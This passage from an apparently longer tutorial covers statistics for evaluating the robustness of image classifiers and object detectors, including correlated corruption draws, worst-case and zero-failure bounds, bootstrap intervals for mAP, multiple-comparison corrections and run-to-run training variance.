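To calculate a correct standard error, testers can average all the draws for each image and treat these averages as the n observations. Pooling all the answers as if they were independent makes the result look too precise. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the pooled one. The gap could be even larger for ImageNet-C, which has 75 versions of each photograph. If the scores for these versions had an average correlation of 0.6, treating them as independent would make the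 standard error almost seven times too small.

### Worst cases and zero failures

More draws give a more precise average, but they also change what a worst-case score measures. If a model fails independently with probability q at each draw, the chance of at least one failure in k draws is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

With q = 5% and ten draws, this is 40%. Failures usually concentrate on certain images, so the figure rises more slowly as draws are added. The middle column of the next table assumes that failure rates follow a beta distribution across images, a common model for proportions, with a mean of 5% and a correlation of 0.6 between draws on the same image.

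| Draws per image | Independent failures | Correlation 0.6 | Same images always fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 10% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 12% | 5% |
| 50 | 92% | 16% | 5% |

All three models would have the same average accuracy. In the rotation tests by Engstrom and colleagues, 48% of images were classified correctly on all ten random tries. If failures had been independent, only about 1% would have been, so the failures were highly concentrated in certain images. Testers who compare two models on a worst-of-ten score should use the same ten settings for both.

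The lowest accuracy measured across a set of test conditions has a similar bias. Suppose a classifier is exactly 75% accurate at each of 31 angles, and we test each angle on a different set of 1,000 photographs. The lowest of the 31 measured accuracies will be about 2.8 points too low on average. Using the same photographs at every angle reduces this bias, because an unusually hard sample then lowers all the accuracies together. The remedy is to select the worst angle on one set of photographs and measure its accuracy on another, as when picking the best of several checkpoints.

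A model with **no observed failures** can still have a failure rate above zero. If the true rate is q, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for q gives an upper limit of about 3/n, known as the rule of three. A detector that misses no pedestrian in 300 independent foggy scenes could still miss one in up to 1% of such scenes. With 30 scenes and ten fog patterns for each, the conservative limit is 3/30, or 10%, because tests that share a scene may not be independent. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 independent scenes without a failure.

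### Resampling whole images for mAP

We compute mAP by ranking boxes from the whole test set together, so we can't calculate its standard error from scores for individual images. The detector in the earlier example found two dogs with confidences of 0.6 and 0.25 and drew a false box at 0.3, for an average precision of 0.83. If the false box is in a photograph without dogs, removing that photograph raises average precision to 1, although the detector's output for the two dogs hasn't changed.

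The bootstrap estimates the uncertainty by repeating the whole calculation on resampled test sets. Russakovsky and colleagues used it for the ImageNet contest, following the earlier Pascal contest. For a test set of N images, the steps are:

1. Run the detector once on every image and save its boxes.
2. Draw N images at random with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
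3. Calculate mAP from the saved boxes and labels of the drawn images, counting repeated images as separate ones.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 1,000 times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

Comparing two detectors means using the same drawn images for both and recording the difference in mAP for each draw. Comparing retention means drawing each photograph together with all its corrupted versions, then calculating clean mAP, corrupted mAP and their ratio for both detectors. Neither comparison requires running the detectors again.

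All the boxes in a foggy photograph share the same fog, which resampling individual boxes would ignore. *A Comparative Study of Modern Object Detectors for Robust Apple Detection* (2026) treats each box or apple as a separate trial when it calculates Wilson intervals for precision and recall at a fixed confidence threshold. These intervals are probably too narrow if some orchard photographs are generally harder than others. Resampling whole images would account for those differences.

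Rare classes add uncertainty because mAP gives every class equal weight. A class that appears in only five test images is missing from some resampled sets and has a very uncertain score in the others. André and colleagues found that in medical classification and segmentation, averages over classes needed more cases for reliable intervals than averages over all cases. The required number ranged from a few dozen to several thousand. When a resampled set lacks a class, testers can leave that class out of both detectors' averages for that set, but the interval may still be unreliable if many classes are rare.

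### Many models and many corruptions

Ten models form 45 pairs, so testing each pair on 15 corruptions at five severities takes 3,375 tests. About 169 of these would be significant at the 5% level even if all the models were equally robust. Papers often put the best score in bold without reporting its uncertainty. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (2025) examined 347 medical-imaging papers and found that many claims of superiority lacked support.

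The simplest remedy is to choose one main comparison in advance, such as accuracy averaged over all 75 corrupted versions. Each pair of models then needs one test, and the results for individual corruptions are exploratory. Cochran's Q test, an extension of McNemar's test, can check whether any of several models differ in accuracy on the same images, but it doesn't identify which ones.

Two standard corrections apply to the remaining tests. Both start by sorting the p-values, where a p-value is the chance of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the models are equal. Holm's method compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, and stops at the first that exceeds its limit. This keeps the chance of any false finding below 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg method compares the i-th smallest p-value with 0.05 × i/m, finds the largest one within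 its limit, and accepts it and all smaller ones. This limits the expected share of false findings among those accepted. The table shows five invented p-values.

| p-value | Holm's limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.011 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| 0.020 | 0.017 | 0.030 |
| 0.045 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| 0.300 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

Four of the differences are significant without correction, three with Benjamini–Hochberg and two with Holm. The number m has to include every comparison made, not just the interesting ones. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, ensures this because it compares all pairs before adjusting any p-values.

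Correcting for multiple comparisons also increases the number of images required. With 45 pairs, Holm's first significance threshold is 0.0011, and detecting a one-point difference at 10% disagreement takes about 16,800 images instead of 7,800. Bouthillier and colleagues point out that the choice of winner becomes partly arbitrary in contests with hundreds of entries, and recommend highlighting every method that the test can't distinguish from the best.

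Counting wins across corruptions is a poor substitute for these tests. If one model beats another on 12 of 15 corruptions, treating each result as a coin toss gives a p-value of 0.035. But this calculation assumes the results are independent, and they aren't, because they come from the same photographs and several of the corruptions are kinds of noise or blur.

### One checkpoint or an architecture

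All the intervals so far treat the trained network as fixed, a limitation that *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (2024) states for the bootstrap. This suits someone who wants to choose between two downloaded checkpoints, since those exact weights will be used. Someone who claims that one architecture is more robust than another also has to consider how the results would change if developers trained each network again. With r training runs of one architecture, all tested on the same n images, the variance of its average score is roughly

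(variance between runs) / r + (variance from the choice of images) / n

A larger test set reduces only the second term.

Accuracy on corrupted images can vary far more between runs than clean accuracy suggests. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* tested its 50 ResNet-50s and 30 copies of a large BiT network on ImageNet-C at the highest severity. The BiT copies started from the same pre-trained checkpoint and differed only in their fine-tuning. The table gives mean accuracy, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

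| Test images | ResNet-50 (%) | BiT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Pixelation | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |

If these scores are roughly normally distributed, one in 20 pairs of identically trained ResNet-50s will differ by more than 6.7 points on pixelated images. The standard error from 50,000 images is only 0.2 points, so a paired test would correctly detect a difference between those two checkpoints. A careless tester comparing two designs could mistake a difference like this for an effect of the design change. The networks' accuracy on clean images barely predicted which would do best under corruption.

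Averaging over corruptions reduces this variation but doesn't remove it. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) trained a ResNet-18 with its robustness method using eight seeds. Average accuracy on ImageNet-C ranged from 34.2% to 37.6%, while clean accuracy stayed between 68.2% and 68.5%. The standard deviation under corruption is 1.0 point, about seven times the standard deviation on clean images, though the paper calls the variance minimal. Every seed beat the single baseline network's 32.9%, so the method probably helps, but its measured benefit ranges from 1.3 to 4.7 points depending on the seed.

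Much of the variation in clean accuracy isn't a real difference between networks. *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (Picard, 2021) found a gap of about 0.5 points between the best and worst of 50 seeds on ImageNet, and noted that researchers widely consider a gap of that size significant. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained 60,000 small networks on CIFAR-10 and split the test images in half to check whether networks that did well on one half also did well on the other. The quarter of networks that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other.

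Jordan then separated real differences from luck. If each network's errors on different images are independent, the variance of its test accuracy should equal the sum of the variances for the individual images, divided by the square of the number of images. Any excess reflects real differences between networks. On CIFAR-10, the observed standard deviation was 0.149 points, and luck alone would produce 0.145, which leaves a real standard deviation of about 0.03. For 1,000 ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet, the real standard deviation was 0.034 points on the ordinary validation set, 0.071 on ImageNet-V2 and 0.257 on the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch. Training runs therefore produce networks that are almost equally good on familiar images but differ more on unfamiliar ones, though Jordan doesn't know why.

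**Detectors** also vary between runs, by amounts that depend on the model and dataset. *Order Matters* (2026) trained four detectors on COCO with three seeds each and found standard deviations of 0.06 to 0.15 mAP. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) reports 51.46 ± 0.82 mAP for five runs on Cityscapes. *Stranger Things* (2026) reports variation of at most 0.5 points on COCO and on a test that shows objects without their usual neighbours. But its two runs of one detector shared the first eight of 12 epochs, so they probably understate the variation from full retraining. None of these experiments measured variation under blur or noise, and the classifier results suggest variation there could be larger.

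Run-to-run variation can differ between backbones, so a single figure for all of them can also mislead. *LUMA* (2026) retrained five backbones three times each for panoptic segmentation, which labels every pixel and separates individual objects. On COCO, the standard deviation across runs was 0.13 to 0.15 points for four backbones and 0.89 for WaveViT-S. *LUMA* uses the average, 0.29, to calculate that two runs of the same model rarely differ by more than 0.8 points. The same calculation for WaveViT-S gives about 2.5 points.

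Three runs are too few to measure the variation precisely. If scores are normally distributed, the 95% interval for a standard deviation estimated from three runs extends from about half the estimate to more than six times the estimate. For example, in *Shortcut Learning in a Public Grape Disease Dataset* (2026), the standard deviation of a small YOLO11 detector's average precision on medium-sized objects was 0.3 points after three seeds and 2.45 after five.

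A few runs also can't show that two methods are equally good. *Adaptive Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition* (2026) compared variants of its method on ImageNet-R with three seeds each. Two variants had almost the same mean accuracy, 85.17% and 85.13%, but the 95% interval for their difference ran from −1.8 to 1.7 points.

The sample-size formula also works for training runs, with the standard deviation between runs in place of the variation between images. Detecting a one-point difference between two architectures with 80% power takes about four runs of each if the standard deviation is 0.4 points, a typical value for the redesigned CNNs that Wang and colleagues trained three times. It takes 17 runs of each if the standard deviation is 1.0 point, as in *Suppress and Diversify*, and about 90 if it is 2.4 points, as found for pixelation.

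Bouthillier and colleagues used measurements from five tasks to simulate the consequences of using too few runs. Calling method A better than method B when a single run of A beat a single run of B by more than a typical published improvement gave about 10% false positives and missed about 75% of real improvements. They propose estimating the probability that a run of A beats a run of B, and calling A better only if the confidence interval for this probability lies entirely above 50% and extends beyond 75%. This test gave about 5% false positives and missed about 30% of real improvements. If scores are normally distributed with equal spread, a probability of 75% means that the mean scores of A and B differ by about one standard deviation of the scores across runs.

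They also recommend changing as many sources of variation as possible between runs, including the starting weights, data order, augmentation and choice of training images. Changing only the starting weights gives correlated results, so extra runs soon stop helping, as do extra draws of the same photograph. Separate searches for good training settings caused about as much variation as different starting weights.

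Testers who can't retrain networks can use many public checkpoints instead, but checkpoints from the same family provide less information than independent ones. The survey by Liu and colleagues includes 11 ImageNet-trained transformers from four families. If scores within a family had a correlation of 0.6, these 11 would provide about as much information as five independent checkpoints, and having each one classify more photographs would not change that.
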